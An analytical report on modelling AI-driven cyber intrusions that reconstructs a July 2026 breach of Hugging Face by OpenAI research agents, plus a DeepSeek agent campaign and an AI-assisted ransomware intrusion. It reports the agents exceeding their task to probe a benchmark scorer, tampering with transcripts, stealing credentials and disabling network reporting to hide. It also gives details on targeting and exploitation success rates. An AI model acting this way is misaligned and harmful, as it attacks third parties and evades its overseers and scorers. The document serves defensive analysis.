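The main figures are in the summary of Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 attacker actions, which it grouped into about 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. It could map the actions to shell commands (text instructions to a computer) and to submissions to the benchmark application on the outside server. The period is just under 108 hours, so the mean attack speed is

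$$\frac{17{,}600 \text{ actions}}{107.8 \text{ hours}} \approx 163 \text{ actions per hour}$$

or one action every 22 seconds. GTG-1002's rate of several requests a second was a peak and counted calls to a model, so comparing the two figures would not reveal which attacker was faster.

The number of actions varied widely from day to day. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals of 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130. These add up to 17,613, as *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out, and 44% of the actions fall on 11 July. A modeller can calculate several different speeds from these figures.

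| Count | Clock | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|
| 17,600 actions | 107.8 hours, first to last recovered action | 163 per hour |
| 17,600 actions | 60 hours inside Hugging Face | 293 per hour |
| 12,699 actions, 11–13 July only | 62.2 hours from midnight at the start of 11 July | 204 per hour |
| 7,677 actions, 11 July only | 24 hours | 320 per hour |
| 6,280 clusters | 107.8 hours | 58 per hour |
| 17,600 actions, shared among 700 agents | 107.8 hours | 0.23 per agent per hour |

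The figure of 293 actions per hour is an easy mistake to make, and it comes from dividing the action count for one period by the hours in a shorter one. The 17,600 actions cover four and a half days, but Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, puts the time inside the company's infrastructure at roughly two and a half days. The count therefore includes 4,914 actions from 9 and 10 July, before the agents had reached any production system at Hugging Face. The figure of 204 uses the same period for both the count and the hours. It is better for a simulation that starts when the attacker gets in, although it still includes a few hours before that point and any commands unrelated to Hugging Face.

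Counting clusters instead of actions lowers the calculated speed by a factor of 2.8, the average number of actions in a cluster. A cluster may be closer to what a simulator treats as one step, such as "scan the surrounding network", but its size depends on how Hugging Face's analysts and their software grouped the commands. The choice of unit matters even more for the message board, which contained about 1.2 million entries but only a little over 70,000 messages and files, because the agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of fragments.

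Dividing the 17,600 actions by 700 agents gives 25 actions per agent over the whole campaign, or one every 4.3 hours. The agents must have worked faster than that. On the message board alone, the 1,200 participants averaged about 58 messages and files each, and METR found that many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The 17,600 actions include only those that left a trace in the logs Hugging Face recovered, and much of what the agents did inside OpenAI's systems left none there. The 700 agents were also not all present throughout, since METR dates the start of the attack on Hugging Face to 11 July. A modeller therefore shouldn't treat 0.23 actions an hour as one agent's speed and multiply it by the number of agents to simulate a larger or smaller attacker.

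The number of events a defender sees also differs from the number of actions. OpenAI describes a control script on compromised machines that checked for new commands every five seconds. One copy running for a day makes 17,280 checks, almost as many as all the recovered actions combined, so Hugging Face cannot have counted the checks as actions. This script may matter more than the agents' own pace for a simulated defender that watches network traffic. Including its checks would also greatly raise the number of network events per command in the conversion used for GTG-1002.

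The measured duration also depends on which event starts the clock. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a security vendor's summary of the timeline, gives 4 hours and 53 minutes from the first foothold to full control of the underlying machines at 19:53 on 11 July. That puts the foothold at 15:00. The interval is 3 hours and 46 minutes if it starts with OpenAI's first confirmed command on a Hugging Face system, at 16:07, and more than 15 hours if it starts when the agents first read internal data, at 04:38 that morning.

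### Actions missing from the logs

Hugging Face gives 17,600 as the number of actions it could recover, so the true total is at least that high. Let $f$ be the share it recovered. If the missing actions took place within the same 108 hours, the true mean speed is

$$\frac{163}{f} \text{ actions per hour}$$

With 90% recovered, it is 181 an hour, and with half recovered, 327. The actions per agent rise in the same proportion.

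Actions missing from before the first recovered one, or after the last, can lower the mean rate because they lengthen the campaign as well as adding to the total. If the agents had made another 200 actions over the ten hours before 02:28 on 9 July, the total would rise to 17,800 but the mean would fall to 151 an hour. The recovered actions therefore give a lower bound on the campaign's total actions and length, but not on its speed.

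Including a missing action would raise the cluster count by one if the action formed its own cluster, leave the count unchanged if it belonged to an existing cluster, or reduce the count by one if it connected two groups that the analysts had kept apart.

Hugging Face gives no value for $f$, and its first disclosure is ambiguous. In one sentence, the company refers to both "tens of thousands of automated actions" and a log of "more than 17,000 recorded events". Read literally, "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, which would put $f$ at 88% or less, but the wording may be loose. How much investigators recover also depends on how well they can read the logs. According to noze, a simple search found only a quarter of the exposed secrets that Hugging Face identified after decoding the agents' traffic.

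Hugging Face could narrow the range with a method METR used to check how complete its transcripts were. METR drew 100 messages at random from the board, searched its transcripts for the action that had written each one, and estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Hugging Face could sample suspicious events from its own platform records and check how many appear in the recovered logs. The result would cover only actions that touched its platform, but those are the ones most simulations need. Any value of $f$ is an assumption until somebody does this.

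### What counts as expansion

Scope expansion is growth in the systems, accounts or organisations an attacker has reached. To measure it, the modeller has to choose one of these units and decide what "reached" means. A workable rule is that the attacker has reached a system after running a command on it or reading non-public data from it. If $S(t)$ is the number of different systems reached by time $t$, the expansion between two times is

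$$S(t_2) - S(t_1)$$

This number never goes down, even if the defender regains control of a system. A model of what the attacker controls at a given moment needs a separate count.

Enumeration, the listing of systems, services, accounts or weaknesses that the attacker could try next, often produces a much larger number than the count of systems reached. Around midnight on 11 July, an agent used a stolen credential to list about 54 server clusters, which are groups of machines that run programs together and are unrelated to Hugging Face's clusters of actions. OpenAI confirmed administrator-level access to one connected cluster and the creation of a privileged program in another. Entering 54 as the number of clusters reached would make the attacker look far more successful than the evidence supports.

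Parallel targets are different from both. GTG-1002's parallel targets were roughly 30 organisations that people had chosen at the start. An attacker can work on 30 organisations at once without getting beyond the first machine in any of them. In July 2026, hundreds of agents worked in parallel on one main target and reached a growing number of systems within it.

According to Tailscale (2026), which makes the software for Hugging Face's private network, the agents used a stolen key to enroll 181 devices in that network, connecting outside servers they controlled. These devices gave the agents extra ways into the network and were not captured Hugging Face machines, though noze describes them as enrolled devices that the agents reached. OpenAI confirmed that agents ran commands on 41 production workers (running copies of a data-processing program). Adding the 181 devices to these workers would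 give 222 systems and overstate expansion more than fivefold.

The main steps, in order, were as follows.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents reached | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 04:01 or 08:30 | A benchmark application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal was running, later the base for the attack | noze for the earlier time, OpenAI for the later |
| 9 July, 18:59 | A user's account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1 | OpenAI |
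| 10 July, 09:41 | Hugging Face user accounts, through 14 credentials exposed on the internet | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A first production worker at Hugging Face, data only | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 16:07 | A production worker, with commands | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 17:58 | Several more workers, out of an eventual 41 | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 19:53 | The machines underneath the workers, 11 in all | Intelliway |
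| 11 July, 19:59 | An internal database | Intelliway |
| 11 July, 22:43 | A shared credential with administrator rights over several server clusters | noze |
| 12 July, 17:06 | An internal storage area | OpenAI |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Private source code, which the agents downloaded | OpenAI |

How quickly the attack expanded depends on the unit counted. Outside OpenAI, the agents reached systems or accounts belonging to three parties: Modal's customer, the user at Organization 1, and Hugging Face. OpenAI found no sign of a break-in at Modal or Organization 1. The attack therefore expanded slowly when measured by organisations, but it went from one worker to 41 in less than two days, though OpenAI does not give a time for each. The 11 machines and 41 workers shouldn't be added together, because workers run on machines and the sum could double-count. OpenAI confirms full control of "at least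 one" machine, which is compatible with the victim's count of 11, but one would be a poor central estimate.

The two times in the first row should also be ranges in any simulation. In the logs Hugging Face recovered, the first administrator-level command on the outside server appears at 04:01. OpenAI dates the first command there to 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator-level access to 11:34. Logs from the server itself are probably more reliable evidence of what ran on it, but neither company has explained the difference.

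### Expansion as a branching process

A simple model treats an intrusion like the spread of an infection. Each system the attacker holds opens $R$ new ones on average, each of those opens $R$ more, and so on. Starting from one system, the expected total after $g$ further generations is

$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots + R^g = \frac{R^{g+1} - 1}{R - 1}$$

when $R$ is not exactly 1. Over five generations, an $R$ of 1.5 gives about 21 systems and an $R$ of 0.8 gives about 3.7. With $R$ below 1 the expansion eventually dies out. Even with unlimited time, an attacker with an $R$ of 0.8 averages only five systems. With $R$ above 1 it can go on growing until the network runs out of systems or the defender steps in.

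Mathematicians call this a branching process. Let $Z_n$ be the number of systems first reached in generation $n$, with $Z_0 = 1$. Then

$$Z_{n+1} = X_1 + X_2 + \dots + X_{Z_n}$$

where $X_i$ is the number of new systems opened from the $i$-th system in generation $n$. The standard version assumes that the $X_i$ are independent and come from one distribution with mean $R$. It follows that the mean of $Z_n$ is $R^n$, which produces the sum above.

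For a given mean $R$, how far an attacker gets still depends heavily on chance. If the $X_i$ follow a Poisson distribution, a common choice for counts of independent events, an attacker with an $R$ of 1.5 has a 22% chance of never getting past the first system and a 42% chance of eventually getting stuck. With a geometric distribution, where more systems lead nowhere and a few lead to many others, the chance of getting stuck rises to 67% for the same $R$. A simulation therefore needs both a mean and a distribution for $X$, and a report on one intrusion provides very little evidence for either.

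The standard version also assumes that an agent is always free to work on a newly opened system, but systems may have to wait in a queue. Suppose ten agents each need two hours to exhaust the possibilities of one system, and $R$ is 1.5. Together they finish five systems an hour and open 7.5 new ones, however many are waiting, so growth is linear instead of exponential. The queue was probably short at Hugging Face, where there were about 17 attacking agents for every worker reached. Queues would matter much more for a small criminal group, or for a group whose agents have to wait for human approval at a few key points, as GTG-1002's did.

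The estimate of $R$ from the 41 workers depends on the number of generations. If the agents reached 41 systems from a single starting system, the formula gives an $R$ of about 1.8 for five generations, 5.8 for two, and 40 for one. OpenAI's account suggests few generations, because the agents used the same weakness on one worker after another. In that case the 41 mostly reflects how many identical workers Hugging Face was running. The agents also moved from a worker to the machine underneath it, and from there to an administrator's credential and other server clusters. These moves are better evidence that each compromise led to further ones, but there were far fewer of them.

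Averaging over all the systems reached doesn't solve the problem. If an intrusion starts on one system and reaches 40 more, the average is 40/41, or 0.98, however it spread. The correct calculation divides the number of new systems by the number that the attacker had a proper chance to work from, which excludes systems reached just before the end.

METR found that a large fraction of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all 11 that it had classed as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them. Recovered actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July. Hugging Face did not cut off the agents' access until 13 July, but a modeller who saw only the daily totals might attribute the drop to the defenders or to the agents running out of systems to attack.

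### Dead ends

To estimate $R$, a modeller needs to know about the systems from which the attacker got no further. An incident report can reasonably omit these, because its readers want to know how the attacker got from the first machine to the stolen data, but the omission makes the estimate of $R$ too high.

Suppose an attacker works from ten systems. Four of them open 12 new systems between them and the other six open none. The true average is 1.2. If the report describes only the four that led somewhere, the average appears to be 3. In general, when a report omits every system that opened nothing, the apparent value is

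$$R_{\text{reported}} = \frac{R}{1 - p_0}$$

where $p_0$ is the share of systems that open nothing. With a Poisson distribution and a true $R$ of 0.8, $p_0$ is 45% and the reported value is 1.45. An expansion that should die out now appears to grow, and the expected total over five generations goes from 3.7 systems to more than 18.

The same thing happens to whole intrusions. With those settings, 45% of attackers never get past their first system. Few of these failures will appear in a public report, so even a complete account of one large intrusion describes an attacker that was luckier than most.

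Hugging Face has been unusually open about failed actions. Fortune (2026) reports its statement that most of the 17,600 actions achieved nothing. Intelliway's summary adds details, including 84 denied operations against a credential store and a failed connection to a managed database. These reports don't give an exact success rate, but "most" puts it below 50%. From 11 to 13 July, the agents took about 310 recovered actions for each of the 41 workers they reached. This ratio is a rough estimate of the actions needed to reach each worker, but it is too high because many of the actions had other purposes.

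The number of failed actions doesn't show how many systems were dead ends, because an agent can fail 300 times on one machine and then find a credential that opens ten others. To estimate $R$, a modeller would need a list of all 41 workers showing which other systems, if any, the agents reached from each. OpenAI gives one clear example of a zero, in which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, got into a worker and obtained temporary credentials but failed when it tried to use them for wider access. For most of the other workers, nobody has published what happened next.

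### From an accident to a deliberate attack

Researchers have already based a Monte Carlo study on this incident, so it matters which of its numbers apply to criminals or state groups. The agents' goals differed from those of both groups. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, which could read their reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many already believed their tasks were impossible. Either way, they had little use for customer data, ransom payments or long-term access. One important coordinator of the agents' wider cheating effort seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when it found no connection to the programs it was supposed to attack.

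The choice of systems and the length of the campaign are therefore poor guides for simulating deliberate attacks. A thief looking for customer records would have followed different leads from the same foothold, and a spy might have stayed for months. The end of the campaign depended on agents' computing budgets, the unexplained mass exit and Hugging Face's response. Only Hugging Face's response has an obvious counterpart in a deliberate attack.

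The lack of damage is also weak evidence that the agents could not cause any. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agents made every destructive request to the company's cloud services as a dry run, which tests a request without carrying it out. But OpenAI concluded that the agents were able to modify Hugging Face's computing infrastructure. A simulation of an extortionist should therefore not assume that the attacker limits destructive requests to dry runs.

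It is unclear whether to adjust the action rate up or down. Criminals would not spend time on a benchmark's scorer, so more of their agents' work would go into the attack. But they would probably have fewer agents, because they would have to pay for them. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits just to analyse the incident. A tenth of the agents might still work at more than a tenth of the speed, because a smaller group might duplicate less work. One coordinator reported "too many duplicate efforts". The mass exit on 12 July could have been a natural experiment on how the number of agents affects speed, but METR has not published how many attacking agents remained.

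A state group would have more reason to avoid detection. Each of the thousands of failed attempts was a chance to be detected, and according to noze's account, several of Hugging Face's security systems produced warning signals that nobody connected in time. The agents took some steps to hide, such as switching off reporting in Tailscale's software. The transcript tampering that METR studied was aimed at the scorer rather than human defenders. A careful intruder might accept ten actions an hour to avoid an alarm, so for this kind of attacker, 163 an hour is better treated as a speed the technology can reach than as a typical one.

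Access to a similar model is another condition. METR attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an internal OpenAI research model, which the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents and never meant to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks, which METR thinks would probably have blocked many of the actions. An attacker using a commercial service would have to get around such safeguards, while one running a capable open-weight model on its own machines would not. A simulation needs separate parameters for these two attackers, because an average would not describe either accurately.

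The victim's weaknesses transfer best, at least to companies with similar networks. Hugging Face wrote that a capable human could have found and used the same flaws, which included overly broad access and long-lived credentials. One store held 136 production keys, and one shared credential gave administrator rights over several server clusters. $R$ depends heavily on how credentials and permissions are set up. An equally skilled attacker in a network with short-lived keys and narrow permissions would gain access to fewer systems from each foothold, so a modeller who reuses $R$ from this intrusion also assumes a network much like Hugging Face's in July 2026.

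## The DeepSeek campaign against 460 targets: enumeration and success rates

Most of the agents' actions against Hugging Face failed, but nobody has published an exact success rate. Better failure counts are available for a smaller campaign, which Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described on 30 July 2026. The attacker was a Chinese speaker in Zhuhai who used the names knaithe and KnYuan and had no known link to any state. They connected DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to Hermes Agent, an open-source framework that lets a model run commands, and sent it instructions through the messaging service Telegram.

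The operator and the agent together attacked more than 460 targets, and the best-known result is three confirmed data thefts, a success rate of about 0.65%. This rate can't be attributed to the agent, because the operator carried out all three thefts by hand. Unit 42 found no system that the agent had broken into on its own.

### The attacker's own files

The agent accidentally exposed the operation when it responded to a Telegram command by starting a file server in the operator's home directory, which put everything there on the open internet. Unit 42's researchers could read the target lists, attack scripts, command history and session logs, including the model's written reasoning. "We could see them testing and trying various attacks," Andy Piazza, who directs threat research at Unit 42, told IT Brew in *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*.

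From this vantage point, researchers can see failures that a victim would probably never report. For example, the agent listed 84 systems running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and failed to get into any of them. It then noted "exploitable probably 0" and looked for other software to attack. The owners of those 84 systems had no break-in to investigate, and many may not have noticed the attempt.

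The record still has gaps. The operator had emptied some directories, turned off local storage of conversations with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and deleted a file that listed an unknown number of further targets. The detailed account of the autonomous attacks comes from a single session in May 2026, and the recovered data stop before any clear end. Attackers who let an agent publish their home directory may be less careful than most, so their success rate may be a poor guide to other attackers' success rates.

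### Enumeration as a funnel

Enumeration produces a series of shrinking counts, from all the systems a search service can find down to those the attacker gets into. The fullest example is the agent's second attempt, which targeted n8n, a program for automating office workflows. The agent found its targets with FOFA, a search service for internet-connected systems.

| Stage | n8n systems | Share of the previous stage |
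|---|---|---|
| Visible to FOFA worldwide | 647,017 | – |
| In China | 25,209 | 3.9% |
| Sampled by the agent | about 100 | 0.4% |
| Probed for their version | about 40 | 40% |
| Running a vulnerable version | 3 | 7.5% |
| Found to have web forms, which the attack needed | 1 | 33% |
| Compromised | 0 | 0% |

Although the funnel resembles the stage model described earlier, it would be a mistake to multiply the shares in all its rows, because the upper rows measure the agent's choices. The agent looked at 0.4% of the Chinese systems because it stopped at about 100, not because the other systems blocked it. Only the rows from the version check downwards are evidence about the targets.

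Even the 7.5% depends on the denominator. Unit 42 reports that most of the systems were unreachable or did not respond. If that applies to the 40 the agent probed, at most 19 answered, and at least 16% of those ran a vulnerable version. A simulation should use the higher figure if it models reaching the target as a separate step, and 7.5% if it doesn't, because the 7.5% already accounts for unreachable systems.

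The agent also scanned "50-plus remaining Chinese targets" and found no publicly accessible forms. Unit 42 does not specify whether these targets were the part of the sample of 100 that the agent had not yet probed or additional systems.

FOFA's six-digit count at the top of the funnel is uncertain, because other services found far fewer n8n systems. *The Ni8mare Test* (King, 2026) reports more than 70,000 found in January 2026 with Shodan, another search service, about a ninth of FOFA's later count. Censys, a third service, counted 26,512 hosts with versions old enough to be vulnerable, while TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue* cites a count of almost 60,000 from Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for weaknesses. The counts come from different dates, and the services may treat duplicates and old records differently. A modeller estimating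 how many targets an attacker could choose from should therefore use a range whose upper end is about ten times its lower end.

Unit 42 also writes that the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes", but shows no calculation. Even 200 hours would mean two hours for each of the 100 sampled systems, which is a long time for choosing an address and checking a version number. The estimate may include the agent's search through ten families of software for a better target. Without a breakdown, simulation designers can't use it to set the speed of a simulated human attacker.

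### Which attempts were the agent's

A modeller has to assign successes and attempts to the right attack track before calculating a success rate. Unit 42 labels the attacks on each product as autonomous or manual.

| Track | Software | Targets counted | Confirmed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Langflow | 84 listed, 1 found vulnerable | None |
| Autonomous | n8n | About 100 sampled, 3 found vulnerable | None |
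| Manual | Citrix NetScaler, which manages remote access to company networks | No total | Data stolen from 3 |
| Manual | Marimo, a programming notebook | No total | Commands run on 11 |
| Manual | Apache Tomcat, a web server | 9 | None |
| Manual | Windows VPN service | 3 | None |

The manual rows account for at least 26 targets (3 + 11 + 9 + 3). Adding the 184 systems on the agent's two lists gives 210, which leaves about 250 of the 460 unassigned. Many of these were probably NetScaler and Marimo systems that the operator attacked unsuccessfully, but the agent may have attacked some of them in sessions that Unit 42 did not describe.

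The number of autonomous attempts could therefore be anywhere from four, if we count only the vulnerable systems that the agent tried to exploit, to about 434, if the agent attacked every target outside the 26. The manual total would then be between 26 and 456.

The "manual" attacks may also have involved AI. The operator had given Codex full access to the directories used to develop attacks, and Unit 42 calls the overlap between those directories and the successful campaigns "notable". The chat logs are missing, so nobody can tell whether Codex helped. The manual attacks therefore can't serve as a no-AI baseline for measuring uplift. They also targeted different software from the agent's attacks, so a higher success rate wouldn't show that the operator was better at hacking than the agent.

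### Two success rates for the whole campaign

The rate for the whole campaign is

$$\frac{3}{460} \approx 0.65\%$$

if success means confirmed data theft. But Unit 42 also confirmed that the operator ran commands on 11 Marimo systems. By the rule used for Hugging Face, the operator reached those systems too, which makes 14 successes:

$$\frac{14}{460} \approx 3.0\%$$

The second rate is nearly five times the first, and most retellings leave it out. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas at Austin, correctly reports that the agent compromised nothing, but it calls the three NetScaler victims "all" the confirmed ones. Cybersecurity Dive does mention the Marimo attack. Which rate a simulation should use depends on the attacker's goal. The campaign had three confirmed successes for a thief who wants data and 11, possibly more,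 for one who wants computers to work from.

If the trials were independent, the usual 95% interval for 3 out of 460 would run from about 0.1% to 1.9%. This interval doesn't account for the deleted target file. If that file listed 500 more systems and none of the attacks on them worked, the rate would fall to 0.31%. If ten of them worked, it would rise to 1.4%. The total of 460 is a lower bound on the number of attempts, but the true rate could be higher or lower than 3 out of 460.

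These rates also aren't comparable with the handful of successes among GTG-1002's roughly 30 targets, because people chose those organisations, while many of the 460 were systems that turned up in a search. Piazza told Cybersecurity Dive that Unit 42 didn't know whether the targeting was intentional or "simply a random list".

### Zero successes and the rule of three

Nobody should set the agent's success rate to zero because it had no successes. An attacker who succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will usually fail 100 times in a row. The rule of three gives an upper limit in such cases. If each of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that they all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no success satisfies

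$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 failures, the 95% upper limit is about 3%.

With $n = 460$, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/460 for this campaign. This is easy to confuse with the observed rate of data theft, which is also 3/460 because there were three victims. The match is a coincidence, since the 3 in the rule comes from the logarithm of 0.05. The 460 is also the wrong $n$, because it includes the operator's manual attempts.

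The right $n$ is the number of autonomous attempts, which Unit 42 does not report. The limit depends heavily on what counts as an attempt.

| What counts as an autonomous attempt | $n$ | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to exploit a system found to be vulnerable | 4 | 53% |
| The 84 Langflow systems and the 40 n8n systems probed | 124 | 2.4% |
| The 84 Langflow systems and the 100 n8n systems sampled | 184 | 1.6% |
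| Every target not known to be manual | 434 | 0.7% |

For $n = 4$ the table uses the exact equation because the shortcut would give 75%. The 53% is a limit on success against a system already known to run a vulnerable version, whereas the 1.6% applies to any system on the agent's lists. A simulation that first draws whether a target is vulnerable and then applies the 1.6% counts the chance that the target isn't vulnerable twice.

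### One setting, many targets

The rule of three also assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts on the same software are not, because many of the systems share default settings.

Langflow has a setting called auto-login, which lets visitors in without a password. The attack the agent tried needed either this setting or the identifier of a public workflow. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, auto-login was on by default in versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. One edition of Langflow's *API keys and authentication* also lists it as on by default, but in a later edition Langflow states that its official packages come with it off. The same agent could therefore do well against installations set up in one month and fail against nearly all of those set up in another.

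Suppose an agent attacks 100 systems running the same software, with an average success rate of 1%. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of no successes is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Now suppose one shared setting determines every outcome, with a 1% chance that all 100 systems are vulnerable and a 99% chance that none are. The expected number of successes is still one, but the chance of no successes is 99%, so a result of zero is almost no evidence about the agent's skill.

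Real targets fall between these extremes because some owners change the defaults. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation $\rho$ between the outcomes of two systems in the same group. If $n$ attempts fall into groups of $m$ systems each, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Treating the agent's 184 systems as two equal groups of 92, a $\rho$ of 0.1 reduces them to about 18, and the upper limit on the success rate rises from 1.6% to about 15%. With a $\rho$ of 1, only two independent trials remain, one for each product, and the limit is 78%. The campaign can't be used to estimate $\rho$, because every autonomous attempt had the same outcome.

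Successes can be correlated too. The 11 Marimo systems all had the same weakness, so the operator may have made one discovery and used it 11 times. A better simulation draws the default setting once for each product and version, then draws which owners changed it. Drawing each target separately gives about the same average number of break-ins but far too few runs in which the agent gets into dozens of systems at once.

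### How narrow the margin was

Unit 42 concludes that "the margin of failure was narrow". Its reasoning is that settings on the targets stopped the agent, and that systems with weaker defaults "would have been susceptible". The evidence for this conclusion is much better for Langflow than for n8n.

The vulnerable Langflow system ran version 1.3.4, which came with auto-login on, but somebody had presumably switched it off. If the owner had kept the default, the system would have met one of the two conditions the agent needed. It is less clear how many other Langflow systems were in the same position, because Unit 42 counts one vulnerable system while the agent's note refers to "all three". Either number is too small to estimate how often owners keep the default.

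n8n was safer in its default installation. King, who works at the security-testing company Horizon3.ai, explains that the attack needs a form open to anyone and a way to read files back from the server, and that neither is present by default. Horizon3.ai checked its customers and found none that were exploitable, even among those running vulnerable versions. These customers pay for security testing, so they are probably more careful than average. But King also searched more widely for a chatbot component, one feature that could expose the files, and found it on only 76 of about 70,000 systems (0.11%).

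At that rate, the agent's sample of 100 would contain 0.11 such systems on average, so the agent was very likely to fail. All 25,209 Chinese systems would contain about 27, or only three if FOFA overcounts systems in China by the same factor as its world total exceeds Shodan's. Some of those would have been patched or would have required a login, though there may be other ways to read the files, which would raise the number. "Narrow" is a fair description of the agent's failure against a single n8n system, because one or two settings made the difference, but few systems seem to have had the right settings. The agent would have needed to try many more systems, which would have taken little extra effort.

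Paganini (2026) writes in *AI Runs the Hack* that the targets' configuration "happened to be tighter than average", a stronger claim than Unit 42 makes. Unit 42 did not measure an average, and King's results suggest that the n8n targets were typical.

Autonomous attackers succeeded in later cases, so the zero was not a general limit on them. In November 2026, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) described attackers using Cairn, another open-source agent framework, to break into organisations autonomously. A month earlier, VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* reported on a different operator's exposed server, with 66 AI-driven operations and 48 systems reached. The ratio of those figures, 73%, is not a success rate, because one operation can reach several systems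 and another none.

### The three compromises in retelling

Several secondary accounts credit the agent with the operator's successes. *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, describes an autonomous campaign against 460 targets in which the AI agent obtained login cookies from three compromised systems. Unit 42 attributes those three attacks to the operator and says only that the operator searched the stolen data for cookies. A modeller who relied on IANS would enter 0.65% (3 of 460) as an autonomous attacker's success rate and label it "reported". The reported number of autonomous successes is zero, and the number of attempts is unknown.

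The 0.65% rate could still be close to the truth, since it is below every upper limit calculated above, but its source and range are in doubt. A simulation with 10,000 autonomous attempts would produce about 65 break-ins at this rate. That result would appear to be based on observed cases, but the evidence is also compatible with almost no break-ins or with several hundred.

Some accounts contradict themselves. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that says the hacker used DeepSeek to "autonomously scan, exploit, and compromise" systems. The explanation below it, also AI-generated, correctly states that the autonomous attacks failed and the manual ones succeeded. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) opens by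 crediting the autonomous setup with at least three breaches but later attributes the data thefts to manual operations.

CybersecAsia also gets a denominator wrong. It reports that the agent found more than 25,000 n8n systems in China and that "every one of them" required a login, but the agent had sampled about 100 and probed about 40. Using 25,209 failures in the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.012% on the success rate, about 600 times lower than the limit from 40.

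Rankiteo, a company that rates firms' security, errs in the other direction by attributing all of the more than 460 systems to the manual attacks and none to the agent. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* states that intelligence gathered by the AI enabled the manual attacks. If that were true, the agent would have contributed to the 14 successes. But Unit 42 describes the manual operations as separate and lists the operator's own searches and scanners as their source of targets.

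Unit 42's report may have caused some of this confusion. Its opening summary describes "autonomous AI-driven enumeration with manual exploitation", which a reader could take to mean that the manual exploitation built on the AI's enumeration. The summary also states that the agent's research led it to all seven vulnerabilities in a later table, although that table marks five of them as manual. One of the other two is the Langflow weakness, which the agent had abandoned before it began the research. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* repeats the summary's claim and then lists the manual attacks under it, correctly labelled as manual.

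## Intrusions completed within hours: time to goal and comparison with human attackers

Unit 42's account of the DeepSeek campaign describes many failures by the agent and no successes, so it can't show how long a successful AI-driven intrusion takes. Two reports from September 2026 describe attacks that succeeded within hours. The ransomware attack on a company that Unit 42 investigated took less than ten hours, and the campaign Google described collected thousands of login credentials in less than six. Before using either figure as a time to goal, a modeller has to establish which events mark the start and end of the measured period.

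### The ten-hour intrusion

The attacker in Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* set the objectives and had several AI agents carry them out. The agents got in through a company's public programming interface, mapped its internal services and collected passwords and access tokens from its source code. They used these to get administrator credentials, then cloud keys, and finally access to the company's own AI services, which the attacker used for further operations.

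The ten hours seem to start at the break-in, because Unit 42 includes the breach of the programming interface in the "10-hour operational timeline". Choosing the victim and setting up the agents would therefore fall outside them. The end point is less clear. The last step in the timeline is the takeover of the AI services, and no encrypted files or ransom note are listed. A modeller could record "first access to control of the victim's cloud AI services, under 10 hours", and label the start and end points as inferred.

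The time to goal also depends on which goal is chosen. The attacker tried to plant backdoors in the files that define the company's cloud systems, but rules that blocked unauthorised changes stopped the attempt. If the simulated attacker's goal is to plant such a backdoor, this intrusion counts as a failure and has no time to goal.

### A speed-up of 8 or 34

Unit 42 compares the attack to "a coordinated effort from multiple red teams", which would take people "around two weeks". Red teams are specialists whom companies hire to attack them as a test. If two weeks means calendar time, the speed-up is

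$$\frac{14 \times 24 \text{ hours}}{10 \text{ hours}} = 33.6$$

If it means two working weeks of 40 hours, the speed-up is

$$\frac{80 \text{ hours}}{10 \text{ hours}} = 8$$

The attack took at most ten hours, so both ratios are lower bounds if we accept the two-week figure. If the attack had taken eight hours, the ratios would be 42 and 10.

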